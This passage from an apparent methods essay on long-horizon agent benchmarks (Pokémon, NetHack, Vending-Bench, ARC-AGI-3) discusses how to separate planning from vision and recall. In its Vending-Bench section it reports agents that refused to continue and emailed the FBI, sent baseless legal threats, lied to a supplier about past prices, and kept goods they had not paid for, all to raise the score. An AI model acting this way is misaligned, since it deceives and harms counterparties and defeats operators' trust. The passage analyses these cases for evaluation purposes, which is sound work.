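Role-playing games have the clearest chains of dependence, because the story often requires the player to have one item before getting the next. Their fixed maps also make contamination likely. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have both reportedly finished FireRed, so completing the game may no longer distinguish the strongest models, although the number of steps and the amount of help they need still could.

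NetHack, an old game drawn in text characters, avoids the fixed map by generating a new dungeon for the player to explore in each game. It is part of BALROG, a suite of games for testing language models, and Li and colleagues list the suite's tasks as taking from 10 to 100,000 steps. A NetHack player needs to remember which objects are dangerous and save supplies for later levels. But death is final, so the *p*^*n* calculation applies directly to fatal mistakes. Li and colleagues also object that agents often die before they can learn anything useful, and that the symbols and rules require a lot of specialist knowledge. These problems are a good reason to give credit for partial progress, and they mean that a poor result doesn't show whether an agent planned badly or did not know the game.

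Li and colleagues designed TextAtari partly to avoid this problem. Their software turns game-state data into sentences, so eyesight plays no part. They tested each game under four conditions:

- the plain description;
- the same description with words such as "ghost" and "ball" replaced by "item";
- the description plus a short manual;
- the description plus an example of expert play.

Manuals and expert examples more than doubled scores on average, but the agents scored below a tenth of human performance in over 90 per cent of cases. Asking the agents to reason step by step had mixed effects.

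These results come from 2025 and from three small models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so we can infer little from them about the leading models of late 2026. To save money, Li and colleagues also stopped each game after 1,000 steps rather than 100,000. At five observations a second, that is less than three and a half minutes of play. Even at that length, the experiments used about 820,000 minutes of GPU time, or more than 560 days on a single processor. Their conclusion that language models lack the mechanisms for "truly extended reasoning" goes well beyond what such a short test can show.

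Strategy games need fewer steps because each step can do more. Li and colleagues list benchmarks on StarCraft II, a real-time war game, and CivRealm, a game of building a civilisation, at about 1,000 steps each. They criticise several such benchmarks, including the StarCraft one, for using "macro-actions", ready-made commands that stand for many smaller decisions, because the step counts then make the planning look longer than it is. The criticism is fair if a macro-action contains the difficult decision. A command to attack that also chooses the units and the route leaves little for the model to plan. But a command to build a barracks may only save the model some clicking, since the model must still decide whether to spend money on soldiers now and go without new workers. A thousand choices of that sort test planning better than 100,000 movements of a paddle.

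Factory-building games, such as Factorio, make delayed consequences unusually easy to see. The player mines ore, smelts it, and builds machines that supply other machines. An agent that places its first furnaces too close together may run out of space many hours later and have to tear down part of the factory. This setback is serious but recoverable, and a program can measure the drop in output and how long the agent takes to restore it. A shortage may also appear several machines away from its cause, so the agent has to trace the problem back. The main risk is that an agent scored on production rate can do well by repeatedly copying one successful design, which requires little further planning.

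### Vending-Bench

Each job in *Vending-Bench* is easy, and the hard part is to keep doing all of them. Backlund and Petersson (2025) chose simple work because an agent that fails at a complex research project may have failed for lack of skill. If an agent can order drinks well in the first week but no longer does so in the tenth, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

In the original version, the agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee to operate one vending machine. It has tools to search the web, send and read email, and check its money and the stock in its storage room. It cannot touch the machine itself, so it gives written instructions to a sub-agent, which can fill the machine, set prices and collect cash. The agent can also write notes in three kinds of storage. Each tool moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours, except one that skips to the next morning.

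The rest of the world is software. When the agent emails a real wholesaler's address, another language model writes the reply, using facts about that supplier from the web. For every product, the same model also sets a normal price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is a measure of how strongly sales respond to price. The simulation calculates each day's sales in roughly this way:

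sales = normal sales × price effect × day and season × weather × product variety

It then adds random noise and caps the result at the stock in the machine. If an elasticity of −2 applied linearly, charging 10 per cent above the normal price would cut sales by 20 per cent.

A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, meaning cash plus unsold goods at their wholesale price. Because the limit was on messages, an agent that sent more messages each day had fewer days to earn money.

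Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and the results varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a net worth of $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907, with a worst run of $369. The one person who tried the task, with no previous knowledge of it, ended with $844. That was below both models' averages but above their worst runs, though the person had only one attempt and so fewer chances to do badly. These scores are now out of date, but the variation between runs is a good reason to distrust any single long run.

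#### How the runs collapsed

Most collapses began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived before it had. A supplier would confirm the order and give an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent would tell the sub-agent to fill the machine. The goods were due later in the day, so the sub-agent reported an error. The agent only had to wait for the arrival email or check again in the afternoon, but it often treated the error as a crisis.

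In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent decided to close the business after about 18 days. When the $2 fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a cybercrime and refused to carry on. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats over goods that had in fact arrived. An o3-mini agent began typing the names of its tools as ordinary text, which did not run them, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the run ended. Agents rarely recovered, but one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent did. It declared the business a failure at message 245, noticed more than 800 messages later that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to restock, and went back to selling.

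The early Vending-Bench runs mainly tested whether the agent could recover from a mistake. To do that, the agent didn't need a long memory, but it had to remember an order from a few days earlier and consider that its first explanation might be wrong.

#### Was the context window to blame?

Backlund and Petersson conclude in their abstract that the agents' breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. They compared the average day on which each model stopped selling with the average day on which its 30,000-token history became full. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. On average, Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its history filled up, and Haiku stopped 24 days before.

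The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its history until day 111. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models rises to about 0.81. Gemini's average and worst scores are identical to the cent, which suggests its entry comes from a single run. The higher correlation doesn't prove that a full history causes collapse, since a model that sends fewer messages per day will both fill its history and stop selling later. Nine averages are not enough to settle the question either way.

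The context window was full once the history reached 30,000 tokens. From then on, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the history stopped growing. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point. This is evidence against the idea that ever longer input confused them, but they may have lost useful information. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with 60,000 tokens of history did worse than those with less, so keeping more history did not solve the problem. A full window probably does not explain the collapses by itself, though forgetting may have contributed to some of them.

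#### The latest edition

Vending-Bench 2 runs every agent for a simulated year, unless it goes bankrupt first, and scores only its bank balance at the end. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but suppliers may now overcharge or try to cheat, deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The harness also has better tools for notes and reminders. Because of these changes, scores from the two editions are not comparable.

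The newest scores are from November 2026, as reported in 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology outlet. It ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first and Claude Fable 5.2 twelfth. The table adds other leading results from Andon Labs' page and its September blog post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs runs most models five times but ran the three in that post six times. A dash marks a missing figure.

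| Model | Average final balance | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |

The spread is still too large to rank Opus 5 against Opus 4.7, but the top models now rarely collapse. Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse. They now also differ in how well they find cheap suppliers and negotiate, so for the strongest models, a task that once measured whether an agent could keep going now partly measures business skill.

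Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. Gemini 4 Carbon reached about 26 per cent of that. The estimate does not come from a person playing the full year, so it gives only a rough idea of how much models could still improve.

The bank balance also rewards behaviour that nobody would want from a real shopkeeper. In one run, Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid its old distributor, lowered them by about 21%, and told a new supplier it had paid the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Money gained this way counts toward the score like any other, so anyone using the balance to measure competence also has to read the emails.

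Another problem is contamination. Fable 5.2 recognised the test and recalled from the paper that every product has a price elasticity, a normal price and a normal level of sales. This doesn't seem to have helped it much. The agent suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of a trap, placed only small orders, and paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. According to Andon Labs, its reluctance to take risks explains only part of the poor result.

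Other researchers have since simulated larger businesses. *AutoVend* (2026) covers vending operations at several sites and describes related benchmarks with online stores and a supermarket. It also notes that testers can learn little from a final balance about why an agent succeeded. Testers who choose a business simulation should therefore also record events during the run, such as the first day without stock and the day the agent refilled the machine.

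### A procedure for choosing

1. **List the dependencies.** Write down several decisions late in the task that require a fact or choice from much earlier. Estimate the distance in steps and in tokens. If everything the agent needs is on the current screen, or still fits easily in its context window, the task does not test long-term memory.

2. **List the costly mistakes.** For each one, work out how an agent could recover and about how many steps it would take. Prefer a task in which most mistakes are expensive but not final, and make sure that a program can detect the mistake and the recovery.

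3. **Try a simple strategy.** Write a short script that follows one fixed rule, such as reordering the same ten products whenever stock runs low. If it scores nearly as well as a good agent, the task needs little planning.

4. **Choose the score and look for ways to cheat it.** Decide what counts as success before seeing any results. Then think of the least desirable way to earn a high score, and record the data that would reveal it.

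5. **Work out the price of a run.** A simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 cost $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Since results vary so much between runs, a task that allows only one attempt is usually too long.

6. **Measure the room that is left.** Run the best current agent several times and compare it with a skilled person or a credible upper limit. If it nearly always finishes, as may soon be true of Pokémon FireRed, completion will not distinguish it from a better agent. If every agent fails in the first few steps, choose an easier version or award credit for partial progress. Repeat the check when a stronger model appears, and read some of its runs to see whether it still fails for the reasons that made the task worth choosing.

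## Telling planning and memory from eyesight and recall

An agent that stops making progress in a long game may be planning badly, or it may have misread the screen or forgotten something it read correctly an hour earlier. An agent that does well may have worked out where to go, or it may be following a walkthrough the model learned in training. Before crediting or blaming an agent's planning, a tester has to separate it from eyesight, memory (what the agent keeps from its own run) and recall (what the model brings from training).

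Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where It Breaks*, a study of an agent that plays Pac-Man, divide each step into three operations. Leaving out the routes that a harness may suggest, they are:

- *z*ₜ = V(*o*ₜ): the agent interprets the current observation *o*, for example by working out where the walls and ghosts are;
- *m*ₜ = U(*m*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ, *e*ₜ): it updates its memory *m* with that interpretation and with feedback *e* from its last action;
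- *a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ): it chooses an action *a*.

If the agent misreads a wall, the error goes into *m* and can spoil a decision hundreds of steps later, when the wall is no longer on the screen. Recall can affect all three operations. If the training data covered the game, the model may use it to recognise an object, "remember" a town it has not visited, or choose a route without working it out. The final action alone doesn't show where an error began, so a tester has to score the operations separately, or supply the correct result for one and see whether the agent then succeeds.

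### The switches in Victory Road

The boulder switches that held up Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Victory Road look like small round marks on the floor. Some viewers of the stream concluded that these models could not see them. That would explain why Opus 4.6 tried every square in the first puzzle, and why Opus 4.7, with its better eyesight, got through.

By contrast, another viewer remembers that Opus 4.6, and possibly 4.5, noticed that the tile looked unusual and considered what it might be. In this account, 4.6 often took it for an item, which it tended to ignore, and at other times dismissed it as floor decoration. Occasionally it identified the tile as a possible switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It also wrote a note on what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. It rarely looked for the target before it started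 pushing.

If that account is right, Opus 4.6 could see the switches at least to some extent, because it described one as a tile. But the account is one person's recollection of months of video, and poor vision may still have contributed, since a vague impression of an odd tile is easier to dismiss than a clear one. Opus 4.7's success doesn't show whether vision was the problem, because the two models differ in other ways too. Opus 4.7 also spent nearly a day on one puzzle before it kept pushing the boulder to the left, even though its notes and stored screenshots showed the switch was there, so the difficulty in that case was reasoning about the puzzle.

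A tester with a saved game at the first puzzle could investigate further by running Opus 4.6 several times with increasing amounts of help:

1. the screenshot alone;
2. the screenshot and the coordinates of the unusual tile, without saying what it is;
3. the same, plus the fact that the tile is a switch and needs a boulder;
4. the same, plus the full list of pushes.

If the agent begins to succeed once it has the tile's coordinates, it had probably overlooked the tile. If it also needs to know that the tile is a switch, it saw the tile but did not understand it. If it succeeds only with the list of pushes, it could not plan them. If it fails even with the list, it has trouble carrying out a plan. The coordinates also hint that the tile matters, but the tester can weaken this hint by listing a few irrelevant tiles as well.

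### Testing eyesight separately

Wang and colleagues measured their model's eyesight without having it play, by asking it to write out the map in each of 531 Pac-Man screenshots. A copy counted as correct only if every square was right. Training raised the share of correct copies from 48.2 to 80.4 per cent. In a separate experiment, they kept the same trained model and changed only how the harness checked and carried out routes, which raised the number of games cleared from 40 to 62 out of 64. The model's eyesight was the same in both conditions, so it could not be inferred from the number of games cleared.

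Researchers can also replace the picture with text. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* describes a harness that reads the positions of objects from the game's data and passes them to the model as lines such as "Box at (2,3)". If the agent improves, poor eyesight was probably part of the problem, but if it still fails, something else is wrong. Eyesight could not explain the failures of the model that Wang and colleagues used, because it received its mazes as text. Before training, it cleared none of 96 games at one level. After training, one version cleared 77 of 96 games at that level but none of 96 at the next, where the mazes were different and held 192 pellets instead of 118.

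Text can make more than seeing easier, though, because someone has to decide which objects to list and what to call them. A line reading "switch at (7,4)" would solve most of the disputed part of Victory Road. Neutral names reduce this problem, as when Li and colleagues replaced "ghost" with "item" in their Atari descriptions. Text may also take up more of the context window than images. *VISTA* (2026), which tests an agent on games drawn on a 64-by-64 grid, reports 71.9 million tokens per game with text grids and 30.7 million with images. A model could do worse with text because its context window fills up sooner.

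Visual aids can be just as hard to interpret. With two files for notes, the VISTA agent scored 70.05. When the harness also stored every frame and let the model review old ones, the score rose to 94.10. Adding exact colour values for chosen pixels raised it to 99.00. The colour values help the model see, but the earlier 24-point gain could come from better memory, a second look at a detail, or both.

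In *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026), models write programs to play 16 games. Some programs receive perfect information about the screen, while others rely on the model's own reading of it. The difference in their performance shows how much poor perception lowers it.

Another way to study eyesight is to use tasks so short that agents have little to remember. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) placed agents at saved moments in ten games and gave them 500 small tasks, such as fishing for a Pokémon. The best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3 per cent on average. Agents often failed to line up with a person or object and interact with it, which suggests problems with eyesight and control rather than long-term memory. The commercial models tested were small and cheap, so the score is weak evidence of how the strongest models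 of late 2026 would perform.

### Which failures point to memory

Poor memory is a plausible cause when an agent deletes notes it needs, trusts a false note, or explores an area it has already solved. For example, an agent that Ashok and colleagues ran on Pokémon Red kept trying to choose its first Pokémon when it already had one.

But eyesight can cause similar behaviour. Opus 4.5 spent weeks checking the same floors of Silph Co., which looked like forgetting, but on some of those visits it had seen the key and taken it for a person. To find the cause, a tester has to trace one fact through the log:

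1. Did the screen show the fact, and did the model describe it correctly? If the description was wrong, the error began with eyesight.
2. Did the agent record the fact in its notes or a summary?
3. Was the record still there when the agent needed it, or had a rewrite or compaction removed it?
4. Did the model receive the record at the moment of the decision? If so, and it acted against it, the agent had the information and failed to use it.

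In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call that last problem "behavioral state decay". In one of their customer-service tests, a traveller claimed to have Gold status with an airline, but the agent searched and correctly found an ordinary membership. The agent still paid compensation later based on the traveller's claim.

False notes are harder to trace because they usually start as a misreading or a guess. Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* describes an agent whose notes called the game Ruby, Sapphire's sister version, for the whole run. The agent never checked the screen to see which version it was playing. The mistake did little harm because the two versions are so similar. But the small model that wrote "All movement directions fail" in Hu's earlier experiment wasted the rest of its run.

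Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a post by Lance Martin, compares the notes two Claude models kept while playing Pokémon, after 14,000 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 31 files and was still in the second town. It had copied down what characters said, and two of its files contained nearly the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files sorted into directories. One file listed lessons from its failures, including the exact position of a wall it had confirmed was solid.

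The newer model clearly kept more useful notes. The comparison doesn't show that the notes were why it got further, since the whole model had changed and a player who has seen more of the game has more to write about. Anthropic also chose which excerpts to publish. One lesson in Opus 4.6's file refers to the bag limit in "Gen 1", a fans' term for the first Pokémon games, so the model may have recalled from training some of what it seems to have learned by playing. A stronger test would give each model the other's notes at the same point in the game.

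### Changing the memory and keeping the model

Several recent experiments vary the memory system but keep the same model making the decisions. Anthropic reports that giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes raised its score on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for information, from 60.4 to 67.2 per cent.

Wu and colleagues went further by adding a second model to manage the memory. It kept a bank of facts and past attempts, and at each step it could send the acting model a reminder or send nothing. With Opus 4.6, a stronger model, in this role, Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 37.6 to 45.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, and from 55.0 to 61.8 per cent on the customer-service tests. When the researchers removed the memory bank and let the second model comment only on recent events, the customer-service score was still 60.8 per cent. Much of the average gain on these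 tests may therefore have come from the second model's comments rather than the memory bank. The bank did seem to matter for the 50 airline tasks, where the score was 78 per cent with it and 62 per cent without it.

Opus 4.6 also served as its own memory keeper, so it had no help from a stronger model. Its Terminal-Bench score rose from 43.5 to 45.9 per cent, a gain of two of the 85 tasks.

In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models with several ways of storing their history. Compaction did not reliably help. Compared with keeping the whole history, one method raised Qwen3.7-Plus's score by about six points on a set of long computer tasks but lowered Kimi K3's by more than ten points on medical diagnosis. A poor result after compaction may reflect the compaction method rather than a general weakness in the model's memory.

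The researchers' own system replaces the history with an explicit record of the current situation and of what the agent still has to learn or do. A checker looks for contradictions in the record, such as a microwave that is both open and closed. On household tasks in a text world, Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded 62.7 per cent of the time with its full history and 88.8 per cent with this system. Without the checker, success fell to 73.9 per cent, which is consistent with the harm false notes do in Pokémon. But the system also lists unfinished goals and steps in when the agent stops making progress, so it helps with planning as well as memory. In a test of diagnosing computer failures, it used about five times as many tokens as the plain history.

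Planning and memory are easier to separate in *MemPlan* (2026), where conventional planning software chooses the next move in a text adventure. When the experimenters removed the record of failed attempts, the agent could still plan, but it went back to ideas that had already proved wrong in the game. The test covered only seven tasks, with three runs of each.

A tester can also question the agent about its own past. *EMemBench* (2026) does this with questions that software generates from each run. A walkthrough is little help because the answers depend on what happened to that agent. A correct answer shows that the agent can retrieve a fact when asked, but the agent may still fail to use it unprompted, as the airline agent did.

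### The Fable 5 replication

Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone described what the harness supplied but left open how much of the game the model already knew. Hu tested both in July 2026, using the minimal harness of screenshots and notes and a Chinese fan translation. The game kept running while the model thought, and Hu stopped the run at 2,000 decisions.

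The agent won its first badge after 1,785 decisions, which cost $65.40. This result supports Anthropic's claim for the opening of the game, but not for the other seven badges.

The model's prompt included the instruction "Do NOT rely on your memorized knowledge of Pokemon games". Yet at decision 78 the agent wrote a note that it would have to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next town, and that item did not appear in the game until decision 219. In the same note, the agent named the Pokémon its rival would later choose. The model also used English names throughout for places whose names appeared on screen in Chinese.

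The instruction could not remove the agent's prior knowledge of the game. Hu points out that a model needs some prior knowledge even to recognise a health bar, so no prompt can cleanly separate reading the screen from remembering the game. The agent waited for the screen to confirm its predictions, so it arguably followed the wording of the rule. But it had much less to work out than a newcomer, because its prior knowledge included where the story led.

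Hu then tried Pokémon Crystal with the same model and harness. In 763 decisions, including restarts, the agent never got past the first route. Hu attributes this to Fable 5 remembering Crystal only in outline. But Ashok and colleagues found that leading models could name nearly all the steps needed to progress through Crystal, as they could for Red. Both could be right, because an agent can know which town comes next without knowing where the gap in a ledge is.

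### The same model in an unfamiliar game

In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu ran a stronger test of recall by having Fable 5 play *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game from January 2026 with a new story. Hu again allowed 2,000 decisions and compared the result with the FireRed run.

| Measure | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in estimated human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
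| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text generated, in tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations recorded | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

The agent got about a third as far and spent 50% more. It updated its notes equally often, but the number of updates is a poor measure of their quality. At decision 456, it said a building in the town centre looked like a Pokémon Center and walked past it. More than 1,100 decisions later, it received a quest that led there but returned to its base instead. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing where the building was.

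Hu thinks the main weakness is in turning pictures into a map, rather than in memory. That may explain many of the collisions, but the mistake about the Pokémon Center looks more like a memory failure. The model had identified the building correctly, but by the time it needed the location, the harness had summarised the history about 55 times.

#### What one run by one author can establish

One run is enough to show that something happened. Hu published the logs, so anyone can check that the agent wrote a note naming the parcel before the game did. That note is evidence that the agent used knowledge from training, and more runs would not change that.

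The size of the effect is less certain. There was only one run of each game, so luck could account for part of the threefold difference in progress. Hu acknowledges that the fan-made game opens with a much harder maze. Measuring progress in human playing time partly corrects for this, but Hu estimated those hours rather than timing new players. The agent also had some prior knowledge, since the fan-made game reuses a building from FireRed and the model remembered its password doors. Hu describes the harness as the same, but had revised the instructions on notes and button presses for the Sapphire run, which came between the two. A careful replication would use identical instructions in both games.

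Ashok and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different model and harness. In their quiz, leading models correctly identified under 30 per cent of the steps needed to progress through two fan-made games, Brown and Prism. The researchers then let the same Gemini agent play Red and Brown. On the first frame of Red, it planned to trigger a scene it had not yet seen, and within about 100 cycles it had chosen a Pokémon, beaten its rival and reached the next town. In Brown, it never left the starting town. The games again have different openings, and 100 cycles is a short test, but the similar results make it less likely that Hu's result was an unlucky run.

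### Controls and their side effects

Each of the following controls changes one source of success or failure, and each changes something else as well.

| Control | What it helps to isolate | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange the map of a known game | Whether the agent follows the screen or remembered geography | Recall now misleads the agent, which is worse than having no knowledge |
| Use a new game | How the agent plays without a walkthrough | Difficulty, graphics and map design change too |
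| Replace pixels with text | How much poor eyesight contributes | Labels explain objects, and long descriptions fill the context window |
| Remove the notes | How much the agent relies on what it wrote | False notes disappear along with useful ones |
| Supply the correct plan | Whether the agent can carry out a plan | A written plan also takes over some of the work of memory |

Hu has proposed the rearranged map, which keeps FireRed's graphics and rules but changes the geography, as the next experiment. It would remove most of the visual difference between the two games. If the agent did badly, however, the tester would not know whether it lacked the skill to explore or kept relying on its memory of the original map, a problem that a new game avoids.

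Superficial disguises are less useful. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned tic-tac-toe into a number puzzle with exactly the same possible moves and outcomes. Performance hardly changed, but the models often recognised the original game from the rules, so the result does not show whether they were reasoning or remembering.

The tester also needs to check that a new game is unfamiliar to the model. *OmniGameArena* (2026), a set of 12 purpose-built games, shows models screenshots and asks them to name each game and explain how it works. For text adventures, *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) builds a map from a walkthrough and asks a model for routes between places without letting it play. GPT-4.1 mini answered only 10.9 per cent of the route questions correctly for the famous game Zork.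 This suggests it had not memorised the routes, though it might still have known the story or the puzzle solutions.

A correct quiz answer does not prove that the knowledge helped the agent play. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), GPT-4o's quiz answer included a specific detail about one adventure game, but the model failed to take the corresponding action when it played. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no such knowledge in the quiz and played better overall. A quiz therefore works best when the tester also checks the log for facts that the agent wrote down before the game revealed them.

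Some effects appear only when a tester combines controls. Suppose that removing an agent's notes hurts its performance slightly in FireRed but severely in a new game of similar difficulty. Together, these results would suggest that the agent needs notes in the new game but can rely largely on what it learned in training when it plays FireRed. The FireRed result alone would suggest that it hardly needs notes.

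## Deciding what the harness supplies

Most controls for separating one skill from another change what the harness gives the model. Before any run, a tester also has to decide what the harness will give the model, because the model no longer has to do any work that the harness does.

Karten and colleagues describe Pokémon agents along five dimensions in their paper on the PokéAgent Challenge, a 2025 competition and benchmark on Pokémon Emerald. *State representation* is the form in which the agent receives the game situation. *Tools* are the operations it can call. *Memory* is what it keeps from earlier steps, and *feedback* is how it learns whether its actions worked. *Fine-tuning* is extra training of the model on the task.

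| Dimension | Minimal setting | Generous setting | What the generous setting takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| State representation | Screenshot | Map, team, items and characters as text | Reading the screen |
| Tools | Button presses | Route finder, damage calculator | Planning routes, working out battles |
| Memory | Recent steps, until they no longer fit | Searchable store of facts | Keeping and finding the right information |
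| Feedback | The next screen | Separate agents that check progress and diagnose problems | Noticing mistakes |
| Fine-tuning | None | Training on the game itself | Learning the game while playing |

### What each setting takes over

VideoGameBench, a benchmark of older video games, gives the model only screenshots as its state representation and buttons as its tools. At the other extreme, the Nunu AI system received the full state of a Pokémon game as data. Many harnesses fall between these two. In their later Continual Harness experiments, Karten and colleagues supply a text map that marks walkable squares with dots, walls with hash signs, and signs or other objects worth examining with question marks. They say a person could read this map off the screen, but according to their appendix it also extends slightly past the screen's edge. The question marks also help the model, because someone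 looking at the screen has to guess which objects matter.

The hand-built harness in those experiments has much more powerful tools. It includes A* (a standard shortest-path algorithm), a chart of which types of Pokémon beat which, a damage calculator and a prepared list of objectives. The model picks a destination and the software plans the route. In a battle, the model can compare numbers instead of recalling the rules.

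Code execution is harder to classify, because the model has to write the program. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a maze game in which GPT-6 Astra could run code. The model first wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and moving guards, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. The model devised the methods and used the tool to carry them out quickly and accurately. ARC Prize still treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the people who set its human baseline had no code interpreter.

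A harness's memory system can do some of the model's searching as well as store information. The PokéAgent harness, for example, ranks stored discoveries by importance when it retrieves them. More information does not always help. With access to Pokémon wikis, the agent sometimes did worse because it found contradictory advice or followed advice for a different version of the game. The researchers left the wikis out of their baselines.

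Feedback can also bring in hidden information. One PokéAgent sub-agent has the model check whether an objective is complete before the agent moves on. Another diagnoses why the agent is stuck by comparing its situation with map data from the game itself. A tester should list the two separately, because the second uses facts that no player can see. Karten and colleagues claim that the public Pokémon streams had no explicit way for an agent to evaluate its decisions. That is too harsh, since the Claude and Gemini harnesses both had critic models in spring 2025.

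Fine-tuning changes the model rather than the software around it, but it belongs on the list because it can replace almost anything else there. The winner of the PokéAgent speedrunning competition had a language model divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each, then trained a neural network to imitate the scripts and improve on them by trial and error. The runner-up used a network trained by trial and error alone. These results show how well people can train a system for a known route, but they provide little evidence of how a general model would cope with a game it had never practised.

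The five dimensions have no obvious place for instructions. One competition team, Deepest, deliberately withheld hidden map data and called its agent fully autonomous. But it also gave the agent a "Guidebook" with instructions on where to meet the rival and which first Pokémon to choose, along with pictures of buildings it had to find. On the five dimensions, this agent could look less assisted than one with a full map and no walkthrough. A tester should add a sixth entry for everything in the prompts about the game.

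### How much the harness can decide

Karten and colleagues report that leading models without a harness completed effectively 0 per cent of the route to Emerald's first badge. The agents wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. The researchers concluded that the models needed a harness to make any progress.

That conclusion no longer holds for the strongest models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached 98 per cent of a longer list of milestones in the minimal harness. In the same harness, the smaller Gemini Flash reached 77 per cent and Flash-Lite 20 per cent. The rise from 0 to 98 per cent reflects easier conditions as well as a newer model. These agents had the text map, and the emulator advanced by a fixed amount after each decision, whereas in the PokéAgent competition the game kept running while the model computed its next action.

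The PokéAgent comparison with coding agents is more informative. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are harnesses that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google built for programming. Karten and colleagues connected them to Emerald with the same kinds of game data as their own agent and with tools for pressing buttons and finding routes. The coding agents still made false assumptions about their progress and lost track of their objectives, while the same models succeeded in the game-specific harness. Since both had the same kinds of game data, the cause must lie in memory, feedback, the remaining tools or the instructions. The researchers blame weak long-term memory and insufficiently detailed plans. They had developed the winning harness specifically for Emerald, so the comparison shows the value of specialised engineering as much as any flaw in coding agents. The early informal test on Pokémon Red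 also suggested that the harness matters, since three companies' models all struggled in the same basic one.

A harness can do so much that the model barely needs to understand the game. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* describes two projects from September 2026 that used Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI. Jev only picks from a list of options. It is not a language model and cannot read the screen or write text. In Christian Mathiesen's project, software reads the game's memory and lists the legal options, and Jev chooses one. In his first version, Jev chose the buttons directly and never left Pallet Town, where the game begins.

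Andrew Boyd's Jev agent finished Pokémon Red with help from Claude Opus 5, which read the game log and changed Jev's options or their wording when Jev got stuck. The project's list of harness changes has 474 entries, and some improvements came from viewers' tips. Saying "Jev beat Pokémon Red" therefore leaves out most of the agent, including a language model far better than Jev at analysing what had gone wrong.

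### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. Since the games are unfamiliar, nobody can put a walkthrough in the harness. Even so, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, in results that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published on the same day.

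The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and all the information needed to solve each game. The model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context-management features that each company designed for its own model. For Astra, the model's hidden reasoning carries over from one request to the next, and the harness uses compaction.

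OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness, as of July 2026, discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

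ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is almost as large when both harnesses run at max effort. Changing the effort level shifts the score by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level.

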